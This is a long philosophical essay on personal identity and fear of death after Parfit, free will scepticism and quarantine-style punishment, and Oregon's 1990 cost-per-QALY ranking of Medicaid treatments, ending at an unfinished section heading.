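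Parfit held that what matters is mostly psychological, consisting of the links of memory, intention and character that normally hold between the parts of one life. These links come in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. A woman of seventy is the same person she was at ten, just as she is the same person she was yesterday, but she has far fewer links with the girl of ten. The division case doesn't prove that concern should follow these degrees. Parfit said it is only the first step in separating identity from what matters, and that the rest should then be easier to accept.

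### Death, prudence, desert and distribution

Parfit thought that a false belief about identity makes people gloomier about ageing and death. He redescribed his own death as only the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones. In these terms, he wrote, "my death seems to disappear". Velleman's *So It Goes* quotes Parfit as saying that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls vanished when he changed his view of identity.

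Redescribing death as the end of psychological connections is less consoling than it sounds. If those connections are what matter, death is bad because it ends them. A widow could describe her husband's death this way, and she would have lost just as much. Parfit's view does remove the thought that death also destroys something beyond those connections.

On the usual theory of self-interest, a rational person cares equally about every part of her future, apart from allowing for uncertainty, so it is irrational for her to put off an ordeal if she knows that waiting will make it worse. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that she might have good reason to care less about some later parts of her life because she is only weakly connected to them. Suppose she can suffer 10 units of pain now or 15 in forty years, and her connection to herself in forty years is half as strong as her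 connection to herself now. If she scales her concern accordingly, the later pain counts as 7.5 units, so she will postpone the ordeal. Other people may still have grounds to criticize her, because this looks more like imposing extra pain on somebody else than like a private mistake.

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit applied the same idea to desert and promises. If a man has little psychological connection with the youth who committed a robbery fifty years ago, he may deserve less punishment for it, and a promise that the youth made may bind him less.

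The distribution of benefits is harder. We usually think hard years at school can be worth it because the same person benefits later, but that making one child suffer for another's benefit is different because nobody compensates the first child. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons and use it against utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare. In *Comments* (1986), Parfit argued that if a life has less unity than we assume, compensation between its parts raises some of the same problems as compensation between people. One could conclude that we should worry about fairness within a life, and hesitate to burden a child for the sake of the adult, or that boundaries between lives deserve less weight everywhere, which helps the utilitarian. The analysis of identity doesn't settle which conclusion is right. A critic can also accept the analysis and keep the ordinary view, because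 a schoolboy still has many more links with the man he becomes than with a stranger.

### Discarding the concern or transferring it

A person who accepts reductionism could stop having any special concern for her own future. Parfit calls the view that she has no reason for such concern the Extreme Claim. John Perry, himself a reductionist, came close to it. He thought that I have some reason to prevent anybody's pain, but no further reason to prevent my own unless it would interfere with my present projects. Richard Swinburne, who believed in a deeper fact about identity, agreed that if there were no such fact, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die.

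The alternative, which Parfit calls the Moderate Claim, is to transfer the concern to the psychological connections that remain. Someone who makes this claim thinks she was mistaken only about what she cared about, like people who loved whales and took them for fish, whereas an atheist who stops condemning blasphemy thinks there is nothing left for the value to apply to.

Parfit at first defended this by comparing the deeper fact to the sun and the connections to the moon, which is faint by day but may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun has set. He later conceded that this was no argument, since "Night is not day", and someone who thought that only the deeper fact justified special concern could say that nothing now does. We also have special reasons to care about our children, although we aren't identical to them, but a supporter of the Extreme Claim can ask why we should care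 now about what happens later to anybody we love. Parfit also noticed that concern for our children differs from concern for ourselves, since a mother may mind her child's pain more than her own but can't fearfully anticipate feeling it.

He concluded that both claims were defensible and said he knew of no argument that refuted either. He still cared much more about his own future than about a stranger's, though less than before. Evolution would produce such concern whether or not it was justified, because animals without it would be more likely to die before reproducing. So the fact that everyone has this concern is not evidence for or against its being justified.

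The choice then depends on what a person thought justified her concern. If she had always believed that her future mattered to her only because she had an indivisible soul, accepting the Extreme Claim is the consistent response to losing that belief. But most people have cared about their future without asking what made it theirs, so they have no earlier theory that commits them to giving up that concern.

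### Johnston's reply

The philosopher Mark Johnston thought that ordinary concern didn't need that kind of justification. People don't first establish that they have a lasting metaphysical self and then infer that they should look both ways before crossing the road. If a theorist discovers that no such self exists, on Johnston's view she has refuted only a theory about ordinary concern.

Parfit argues that personal identity doesn't matter in itself. If one fact just consists in others, he says, only those others can matter in themselves. Suppose surgeons replace your diseased brain cells with healthy duplicates. They can remove and replace a hundredth of the brain at a time, or remove all of it first and then insert the same new cells. On one common account of identity, you survive the first procedure and die in the second. Yet both procedures produce the same brain and differ only in the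 order of the removals and insertions. If that order doesn't matter in itself, Parfit concludes, it doesn't matter that the second procedure would end your existence.

Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and answers it with an Argument from Above, which says that the smaller facts may matter because together they make up a larger fact that matters. Parfit replied with the case of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. If the heartbeat is worth nothing in itself, it seems odd to value it because it lets us call the patient alive. He thought that doing so treats language as more important than reality.

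This example is persuasive partly because many people already think that life without consciousness is worth little. Other cases favour Johnston. Promises matter, even though a promise consists in somebody saying certain words in certain circumstances and the sounds have no importance in themselves. Parfit could answer that the circumstances include one person inviting another to rely on her, which matters in its own right. It does, but we recognize its importance because we already understand promising, so we can't always work out the value of the whole by judging the parts first.

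Johnston also argued that Parfit's method would imply that nothing matters if everything consists in facts about particles, since no such fact matters in itself. Parfit answered that he meant a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who knows all the facts about bodies and psychological connections, and understands the word "person", can work out whether a person has survived. But nobody could work out that a woman was in love from the movements of her particles and a knowledge of English. This meets the objection, but it limits Parfit's argument to cases where only a question of wording seems to remain, such as division and the brain operations, and excludes ordinary deaths.

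Johnston could therefore accept most of Parfit's analysis and leave people's ordinary concerns as they were. In *Reasons and Reductionism* (Johnston, 1992), he wrote that where our practical concerns survive criticism, the boundaries they draw are as "deep" as anything gets. Someone about to divide into two people could reasonably extend her self-concern to both, but he thought this exception didn't show that identity is unimportant in the rest of life. The same reply defends other attitudes, such as pride and shame. *Lidské identity, lidské hodnoty*, a Czech book on identity and value, notes that I can be proud of a success, or ashamed of an act, only if it was mine. Someone who bases her concern on degrees of connection instead of identity would have to treat pride and shame as matters of degree too.

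Johnston's reply depends on the words "survive criticism". A concern could survive because it has withstood criticism or because nobody has criticised it. His later work also gives metaphysics more influence. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) discusses Johnston's worry about "personites", beings like persons but shorter-lived. Johnston thinks that if personites existed, they would have the same moral status as persons. A student who spends a dull year learning Norwegian may then burden a personite that ends before she gets to Norway. Johnston finds this untenable and concludes that there are no personites. Kowalczyk draws on Johnston's earlier debate with Parfit to argue that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites exist. If ordinary concern never needed a metaphysical basis, it is hard to see why personites should threaten it.

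In *Surviving Death* (2010) Johnston went further and made identity depend on concern. According to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, he compares identity to colour, which depends partly on how people respond to a surface. On his view, a very good person gives other people's interests the same weight as her own, so she lives on in those who come after her. If that is right, concern can't rest on a mistake about identity in the way Parfit supposed, because it helps to determine what identity is. But most people who want to survive would not feel that this kind of survival gave them what they wanted.

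### Values that refer to things missing from physics

Johnston's reply works as long as people can keep using their ordinary concepts. Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that they always can. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. It represents the world as everyday objects, and its goals refer to those objects. A prankster replaces this representation with one based on modern particle physics. The new representation contains no coins, so the robot's goals no longer apply to anything, and it crashes.

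Dai suggests that people also divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter". A selfish man gives special treatment to whatever his picture of the world labels as himself. Physics contains no such label, and no tag showing how much pain each person is in. People avoid the robot's fate because they never really replace their picture, but go on thinking about selves and pains and use physics only for limited purposes. Dai calls this "rather clever", since nobody has to decide which movements of particles make up a pain or a self. But he doubts it would work in a future where people have many copies or merge into group minds. For instance, someone who believes in equal votes would have to decide whether a man with a thousand copies gets one vote or a thousand.

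One commenter distinguished between things that aren't fundamental and things that aren't real. Coins are made of particles, so a better-designed robot could learn to find them again. An indivisible soul isn't made of anything, and if there are no souls, even the best robot couldn't find one. Another commenter said he had no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. People can keep their concern for survival in its old form if the self they care about is like a coin, but not if it is like a soul. Parfit's cases suggest that the ordinary idea of the self is a mixture of both. People accept that their lives consist of bodies and experiences, but still feel that there must be a yes or no answer to whether they are the person who wakes up on Mars.

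Dai thought there might be no principled way to carry human values over to a better picture of the world, in which case some people's nihilism would be justified. He wasn't reassured that many people have lost their faith in God without losing their values, because a world of selves, other people and matter is much the same with or without a god. A commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who had put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else would, after losing her faith, suddenly have to make choices she had never needed to think about.

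Another commenter described two weeks of depression after he stopped believing that the universe had a meaning. He then noticed that he still cared about things, and decided that this was enough. This is one person's story, but researchers can study what happens to a value in people who reject its supposed basis.

### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

Buddhist philosophers have long taught that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self, and that giving up the belief should reduce the fear. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this with Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans recruited online. They asked 520 people how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, and whether they had a core self that stays the same. Nearly 1,600 people then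 rated what would frighten them about dying in a year's time. Four of the items, such as "the loss and destruction of the self", concerned self-annihilation.

The researchers also asked all the participants except the lay Buddhists to imagine having six months to live. They could take one dose of medicine that would give them another six months, or let a stranger with the same illness have it. The stranger would gain anything from a month or less to more than five years.

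| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Kept the medicine whatever the stranger would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
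| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, and 95% of them said its absence was a reason not to fear death. Yet they feared self-annihilation far more than any other group. When 30 senior Buddhist scholars answered as a good Buddhist should, their average score for this fear was 2.23. The monastics were not more afraid of death overall, because the full scale also covers worries such as what will happen to one's family, on which they scored much like most other groups. They did not believe less in an afterlife either.

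Nichols and colleagues think the monastics sincerely denied the self but still felt that they had one. When a person remembers her first kiss, it seems to have happened to *her*, whatever she believes about selves. The monastics may have lost only the belief that this self continues after death, in which case death would threaten the only self they still felt they had. Buddhist tradition similarly distinguishes a philosophical belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an innate one, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

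The study gives good evidence that people can reject the supposed basis of a value and still keep the value. This fits Parfit's view that hard reflection could only briefly stun our natural concern for ourselves. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said that metaphysics may change our beliefs about whether an attitude is justified without changing the attitude.

The results are less helpful for deciding between Parfit and Johnston. If the monastics' fear comes from a leftover feeling of being a lasting self, it might disappear in someone who lost that feeling as well as the belief, but it would remain if it never depended on any view of the self. The other groups give Johnston some support, because American Christians and lay Tibetans fear annihilation almost equally despite differing widely in how much they believe in a core self. But his view doesn't predict that the monastics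 would be *more* afraid, so something else about them probably matters. Perhaps they think about death more often, or people who fear death are more likely to enter a monastery. The study compared groups at one time, so it can't rule out either possibility.

Some of the measures are also doubtful. Among the Hindus, 67% said that the absence of a lasting self helped them face death, although as a group they firmly believed in a core self, so ticking a consolation on a list evidently doesn't show that a person believes it. The question about medicine was hypothetical, and the monastics may have thought that their lives would do more good than a stranger's. The monastics all belonged to one Buddhist tradition.

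Even a perfect study of this kind couldn't show whether the fear is justified. If experienced meditators did not fear annihilation, they might have seen through an illusion, or they might have trained themselves out of a reasonable concern. A drug could also remove the fear of death, but that wouldn't prove the fear was unjustified.

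## Deserved punishment if free will is doubted

Parfit thought that an old man might deserve less punishment for a crime he committed when he was young. Free-will sceptics go further and deny that anyone deserves to suffer for what they did.

In *Retributivism, Free Will, and the Public Health-Quarantine Model*, the philosopher Gregg Caruso writes that retributivists believe wrongdoers who have no excuse are morally responsible for their acts and deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong. The punishment need not deter anybody, reform the offender or keep him off the streets. Immanuel Kant gave the purest example in 1797, when he imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He said that they must first execute the last murderer in the prison, because the man should suffer what his deeds deserve even if no good comes of it.

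Philosophers say that a person deserves to suffer in the "basic" sense if he deserves it simply because he did wrong and knew it. By contrast, if a teacher announces that anyone who talks will miss break, a boy who talks deserves to miss it only because of a rule that exists to keep the class quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* says that all sceptics think there is no justification for basic desert, or for the retributive punishment, resentment and indignation that depend on it. A sceptic can still say that murder is wrong and that murderers are dangerous.

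### Pereboom's four cases

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their acts even if determinism is true, as long as they act on their own desires and can respond to reasons. Derk Pereboom argues against them with four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for personal gain.

- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes him reason selfishly, and he decides to kill White.
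- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to the same decision.
- Plum's family and neighbours trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
- Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and his genes and circumstances have made him reason in this way.

In each case Plum acts in character, approves of his own desire, and would have spared White if he had expected to be caught. According to IEET, a technology-ethics institute, his decision always meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible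 either, and thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control settled his decision every time.

Determinism may be false, but Pereboom doesn't think this alone would make anyone deserve punishment. If a chance event in Plum's brain settles whether he kills White, Plum himself doesn't settle it. To deserve punishment, he would need a power to cause decisions without anything causing him to use it. Pereboom finds such a power conceivable but hard to fit with what physicists know.

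Some compatibilists reply that a man whose thoughts depend on someone else pressing a button isn't reasoning for himself, so he never met their conditions for responsibility. Pereboom can usually answer by making the interference rarer or subtler. Michael McKenna suggested a bolder reply, which starts with the ordinary Plum and works back to the manipulated one. Most people think the ordinary Plum is responsible. If he is, and none of the differences between the cases matter, the manipulated Plum must be responsible too, however odd that sounds. Pereboom's argument shows at most that Plum is responsible in all the cases or in none. People who are surer that ordinary murderers are responsible than that manipulated ones aren't have some reason to follow McKenna.

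Caruso argues that sceptics about free will win if the arguments on both sides are equally strong, because retributivists want to harm people deliberately and so carry a heavy burden of proof. Someone who is 60% sure that offenders have the necessary free will accepts a 40% chance that all the suffering she imposes for the sake of desert is undeserved, and no criminal court would convict with that much doubt. Critics answer that anyone who wants to detain people for other reasons has to meet the same standard. That is fair, but researchers can at least study whether detention prevents violence, whereas nobody knows how to test whether a burglar had ultimate control over his decision.

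### Detention modelled on quarantine

A health officer may isolate a traveller with a deadly infection even though the traveller isn't to blame for catching it. Pereboom argues that the state may detain dangerous offenders on the same grounds. The comparison also limits how the state may treat them. The officer may not make the traveller's stay unpleasant to teach her a lesson, and must try to cure her and release her once she is no longer infectious.

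Caruso's *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* (2018) responds to the common complaint that free will sceptics can't deal adequately with crime. It starts from Pereboom's quarantine analogy and adds principles from public health ethics, which give priority to prevention and social justice. Health officials isolate people with cholera, but they also clean the water. When a heroin addict commits a burglary, Caruso would ask what might stop the addict from doing it again and whether treatment or housing would have prevented the first offence. A retributivist also has to ask how much the burglar deserves to suffer.

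This replacement keeps most of what people want from criminal justice, including safety and the reform of offenders, but gives up the idea that an offender's suffering is good in itself. The philosophers P. F. Strawson, Manuel Vargas and Saul Smilansky doubt, for different reasons, that people should give up as much as Pereboom and Caruso propose.

### Strawson on resentment

Strawson, who had accused Carnap of changing the subject, thought that sceptics misunderstood what responsibility rests on. His *Freedom and Resentment* (2003), first published in 1962, begins with the attitudes people have towards those who treat them well or badly. You resent a man who spills coffee on you out of contempt, but not one who spills it because someone bumped into him. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and indignation "reactive attitudes", and thought they belonged to ordinary human relationships whatever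 people believed about what causes people's actions.

People sometimes suspend these attitudes. They may stop resenting a man with severe dementia and treat him as someone to manage or care for. Strawson thought we couldn't treat everyone like this all the time and still have friendships, quarrels or love affairs. He added that if we could choose whether to do so, the rational choice would depend only on the gains and losses to human life, not on whether determinism is true. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, quote a later book in which he described the disposition to have these attitudes as "naturally secured against arguments". Johnston defended ordinary concern for survival in much the same way, by denying that it had ever rested on a theory.

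McGeer (2014) finds three strands in Strawson's defence: a naturalist appeal to what people are like, a pragmatic emphasis on everyday practice, and a consequentialist concern with results. The naturalist strand can't justify much alone, since a feeling may be both unavoidable and unfair. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi finds a stronger argument in Strawson's essay. On her reading, people excuse the man with dementia because he is an exception. Determinism applies to everyone, and not everyone can be an exception, so it can't show that holding people responsible is unjustified.

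A sceptic can answer that an excuse doesn't have to be rare. If everyone in a village has flu, they are all still ill. Pereboom said that Plum didn't control the causes of his decision, and this could be true of everybody. Strawson would reply that ordinary excuses concern ill will and incapacity, and that Pereboom has added a demand for ultimate control which people don't make when somebody spills coffee on them. It is less clear whether people make this demand when they send someone to prison.

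Even if Strawson is right about resentment, he has not shown that suffering is good in itself. He thought indignation includes a readiness to accept the offender's suffering, but a woman can resent her brother for years without wanting him to suffer, and she may forgive him as soon as he apologizes. Pereboom would replace her resentment with hurt, disappointment and a wish that her brother would change. Her complaint may lose some of its force, but she could still say that he treated her badly and ask him to stop. In Strawson's own terms, the case for keeping resentment is much better than the case for Kant's execution, from which nobody on the island gains anything.

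### Vargas's revised concept of responsibility

Vargas partly agrees with sceptics about free will. He grants that the ordinary concept of responsibility includes a kind of freedom that people probably don't have, but he thinks sceptics are wrong to give up the concept. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he proposes to revise it and keep the practice of praise and blame. People revised their concept of water in the same way when chemists showed that it wasn't an element, rather than concluding that there was no water.

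Vargas justifies praise and blame on the grounds that they make people better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. When parents blame a girl for teasing a classmate, she learns to notice how the classmate feels. On this account, she is responsible if she can recognize the relevant considerations and respond to them, which she may be able to do even if determinism is true. Vargas applies the justification to the practice as a whole, so her parents can simply think she deserves a scolding, without calculating the benefits each time.

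This is close to what Carnap called explication, and it is open to Strawson's objection that it changes the subject. A retributivist could say that the girl now "deserves" a scolding only in the way that the boy who talks deserves to miss break. Vargas can reply that he has kept the distinctions people rely on, such as those between malice, accident and incapacity. But the revised concept can't justify the execution Kant called for. If punishing some type of crime never improved or protected anyone, Vargas would have no reason to keep punishing it.

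Vargas and Pereboom therefore disagree less about prisons than about words and everyday blame. Vargas's view has an advantage in everyday life, because it lets people go on blaming each other in familiar terms. In court, those terms may be a disadvantage, because when a judge tells a man that he deserves ten years, he and the jury will probably take "deserves" in the old sense.

### Smilansky and the cost of humane detention

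Smilansky agrees with sceptics that nobody has the ultimate control needed for basic desert, but he thinks it is fortunate that most people believe otherwise. In his view, the false belief helps them feel remorse, take pride in their efforts and respect the innocent. If they lost it, they might excuse themselves too easily. This position, known as illusionism, gives philosophers a reason not to spread the truth about free will. It offers little help to someone who has already accepted the sceptic's argument, since she can't go back to believing in desert just because the belief would be useful.

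Smilansky also argues that acting on the sceptics' view would do too much harm. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), he says that sceptics may separate dangerous people from society but must then give them "funishment", a pleasant form of detention, instead of punishment. Vilhauer sets out the reasoning in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*. If offenders don't deserve to lose their liberty, detaining them is a great injustice, and the state owes them heavy compensation. But the more pleasant the state makes detention, the less detention deters crime, and at some point it becomes an incentive to commit crimes.

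Even partial compensation for prisoners could make crime worthwhile. Suppose a burglar gains £2,000 from each job and has a 10% chance of being caught, and that prison is as bad for him as losing £50,000. His expected loss is £5,000, so he doesn't burgle. If the state makes up for 80% of the hardship, prison is only as bad as losing £10,000, and his expected loss falls to £1,000. He now has a reason to burgle, and if the police catch him, the state has another person to compensate.

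Pereboom replies that the state owes detainees decent conditions and help, but not luxury. This fits how governments treat people in actual quarantine. In 2021, Britain made travellers from high-risk countries pay for their own quarantine hotels, though they could have avoided the bill by not travelling. Most people would also hate to lose their freedom, even in comfortable conditions. Smilansky answers that any move towards funishment would still weaken deterrence. He is probably right, but his argument works only if the effect is large, and its size depends on how much compensation the state owes.

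Vilhauer proposes a different solution, based on John Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. The people choosing don't know whether they will turn out to be criminals or victims, and they may not assume they could avoid crime by trying. They would probably accept some unpleasant penalties if these prevented much worse suffering. If so, a detainee has no claim to full compensation, because he is subject to a rule he would have chosen. This goes beyond quarantine, since it allows penalties meant to deter, but it still places no value on suffering that does no good.

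### What happens when people doubt free will

Smilansky calls the public rejection of free will a dangerous gamble. *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) provides the best-known evidence for this. In its first experiment, 30 undergraduates each read a passage by the scientist Francis Crick that either called free will an illusion or didn't mention it. They then did 20 sums in their heads on a computer that would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

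Some of these students may have been passive rather than dishonest, so Vohs and Schooler designed a second experiment in which cheating took some effort. They assigned 122 students to five groups. One group read statements supporting determinism, another read statements supporting free will, and a third read neutral statements. Students in these three groups then marked their own answers to 15 exam problems, shredded them and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. The experimenter marked the other two groups' answers. The students who had read about determinism and paid themselves took the most money.

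In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues calculated the effects on cheating as 0.88 and 0.84 standard deviations. These are large effects, but the evidence for the second is weaker than it first appeared. Vohs and Schooler knew only the average amount taken in each small group of students who paid themselves, but their published analysis treated each student as a separate observation. In their corrected version, the overall difference between the five conditions has a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the planned comparison of the determinism group with the rest still passes at 0.01.

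Other researchers mostly failed to replicate the effect. A replication of the first experiment, published in 2015 as part of a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, found no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5* used easier arguments and a better measure of belief, but still didn't find the effect. Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies of 162 to 982 participants and described their efforts as "largely unsuccessful". In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, Damien Crone and Neil Levy instead studied the beliefs that people already had. In four studies, believers in free will didn't behave more morally than others. People who said that being moral was important to them did cheat less, so the studies could have detected a similar link for belief in free will.

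*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), by Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the main results in standard deviations. A negative number means that people who read or watched material against free will scored lower than the comparison group.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correction for bias |
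|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31, depending on method |
| Antisocial behaviour, including cheating | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating alone | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The correction adjusts for the fact that small studies tend to be published only when they find an effect. Here the small studies tended to report large effects and the large studies almost none. The corrected estimates of zero for cheating and punishment are rough because there were so few experiments on them.

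Many sceptics hope that people who doubt free will would punish less harshly, so the result for punishment matters as much to them as the result for cheating does to Smilansky. Experiments published by Azim Shariff and colleagues in 2014 supported this hope. In one, participants read that treatment would almost certainly stop a killer from reoffending, and then recommended a prison term. Those who had read an argument against free will recommended about five years, while the others recommended about ten. According to *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026), such experiments reduce support for making offenders suffer but not necessarily for punishment meant to deter. The meta-analysis casts doubt on whether the reduction is reliable. It also cites a study in which professional judges believed less in free will after reading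 arguments against it but gave the same judgments.

In their own survey of 8,917 people, Walton and colleagues asked how much punishment somebody deserves for minor wrongs such as keeping extra change or denting a parked car and driving away. People who believed more strongly in free will were only slightly more punitive. Compared with others in the same country, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger gave punishment ratings 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The survey can't show which causes which, and people who want to punish may believe in free will partly for that reason.

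Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that the effects are weak because people judging a wrongdoer ask whether he was able to choose, and don't use their general belief about free will. This supports Strawson's claim that blame doesn't depend on a theory, at least as a description of what people do.

The experiments therefore give no good reason to hide arguments against free will to prevent cheating, or to expect that publicizing those arguments would make courts more merciful. But they don't rule out either effect, because the changes in belief they produced were small and brief. Most participants read a short text, which lowered the average person's belief in free will only to about the 39th percentile of the comparison group, and the change faded within the session. Nobody has run an experiment on a society whose members grow up without believing in free will, which is the kind of society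 Smilansky fears and Pereboom hopes for.

### Proportionality and the protection of the innocent

Desert also limits punishment, because a retributivist must not punish a thief more than he deserves or an innocent person at all. Sceptics who think nobody deserves to suffer need other grounds for both limits.

Suppose a sheriff could prevent a deadly riot by framing a harmless drifter. Free will sceptics can object without appealing to desert. On the quarantine model, the state may detain people because others have a right to defend themselves against a threat, and the drifter isn't a threat. This answer works only if the sceptic also holds that people have a right not to be used for the benefit of others. Pereboom thinks people have this right whether or not they have free will. A utilitarian sceptic will find it harder to explain why framing the drifter is wrong.

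Caruso keeps a form of proportionality, in which the state should use the least restrictive measure that deals with the danger and accept greater restrictions only for greater dangers. Locking a woman up for decades because she will probably shoplift for the rest of her life would do far more harm than she does. But a man who has injured someone in a fight, and who remains violent despite treatment, might never be released. A retributivist would have to release him after the few years he deserved. Free will sceptics can't guarantee him a release date, though they can require regular reviews and make the state prove that he is still dangerous.

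Retributive proportionality is also less exact than it sounds. Retributivists can say that robbery deserves more punishment than theft, but it is hard to see how they could show that a burglar deserves six months rather than six years, since doubling every sentence would leave their ranking of crimes unchanged.

The quarantine model is hardest to defend when applied to dangerous people who haven't done anything yet. Health officers isolate carriers before they infect anyone, so it seems the state could detain future murderers before they kill. Sceptics answer that predictions are too unreliable. Suppose 1 person in 100 will commit a serious assault, and a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous people and 90% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it will identify 90 of the 100 who are dangerous and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 who aren't. If the state detained everyone flagged, it would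 lock up eleven harmless people for each dangerous one. A past assault is better evidence of danger, so sceptics have a reason to treat convicted people differently.

That reason gets weaker as predictions improve, whereas a retributivist can object to detaining the innocent however good the test is. H. L. A. Hart offered a better protection that doesn't require basic desert. If the state punishes only people who choose to break the law, everyone can plan their lives and know how to stay out of prison. This requires people to be able to understand and obey the law, which most can do even if determinism is true. Like everybody else who refuses to imprison the innocent, a sceptic who adopts Hart's rule has to accept some crimes that early detention would have prevented.

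If nobody deserves punishment, it is hardest to justify punishing someone who did something terrible but is no longer dangerous. In 2015, a German court sentenced Oskar Gröning, aged 94, to four years in prison as an accessory to 300,000 murders at Auschwitz, where he had sorted the money taken from prisoners. A free will sceptic could support the trial because it established what he had done and let survivors speak about it in public, and she might hope that it would deter others. Eva Kor, who had survived the camp as a child, said that she would have preferred him to speak out against neo-Nazis. Someone who thinks that Gröning should have gone to prison even if it would have helped nobody values desert for its own sake, and would lose something by accepting the sceptic's view.

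## Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments

Officials with a fixed budget often have to choose between moral values by a deadline. In 1989 Oregon's legislature voted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. According to *Priority setting in health care*, the state at that time covered people with incomes up to 58% of the federal poverty level and wanted to cover everyone below 100%. It couldn't afford every treatment for all of them, so it planned to rank treatments, pay for them from the top of the list down, and stop when the money ran out.

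Insurers usually decide what to cover based on what patients need. But a man with appendicitis and a woman with a cracked tooth both need treatment, and the concept of need gives no way to compare the two cases. A commission of eleven volunteers, five of them doctors, tried to replace need with a more exact concept, the cost per unit of health a treatment produces. This was an explication in Carnap's sense, and it would determine which treatments poor people could get.

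### How the commission measured health

The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poor health counts as less, and death counts as 0. (This measures only health, which is narrower than the welfare that monists care about.) Suppose a patient will live for ten more years either way, at a quality of 0.8 if she has a $6,000 operation and 0.5 if she doesn't:

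(10 × 0.8) − (10 × 0.5) = 3 QALYs gained

$6,000 ÷ 3 = $2,000 per QALY

The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) works through the treatment of heart attacks as an example. Doctors estimated how patients would be doing five years later with and without treatment. To find out how bad each result was, interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to score symptoms and disabilities from 0 to 100. The commission then converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

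| Result after five years | Score | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Chest pain | 0.747 | 30% | 30% |
| Shortness of breath | 0.682 | 30% | 20% |
| Return to former health | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Average score | | 0.729 | 0.561 |

Treatment raises the average score by 0.168. The whole gain comes from the 20 additional patients in every 100 who survive, half of them short of breath. The typical patient was 46 and the commission assumed a life expectancy of 75, so it multiplied 0.168 by 29 years to get 4.9 QALYs. Treatment cost about $32,500, or roughly $6,660 per QALY.

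### Tooth caps and appendectomies

In May 1990 the commission released a draft list that ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by figures of this kind. David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, published some of the results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The cost per QALY in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years it lasts | Cost | Cost per QALY | Rank |
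|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $119 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 | 372 |
| Splints for jaw-joint disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $123 | 376 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 | 377 |

Oregon ranked surgery for ectopic pregnancy and for a burst appendix just below minor dental work, even though both conditions can easily kill if untreated. This was because one appendectomy cost as much as 150 tooth caps. The appendectomy gave one person about 47 QALYs, while the caps gave 150 people about a third of a QALY each, or 48 in total. If only the total matters, the two are about equally good uses of the money.

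Patients would probably still have got their appendectomies, because these ranked 377th, in the top quarter of the list. But hardly anyone could accept a method that ranked tooth capping above appendectomies, and after a public outcry the commission stopped ranking treatments by cost per QALY alone.

### Hadorn's explanation and its rival

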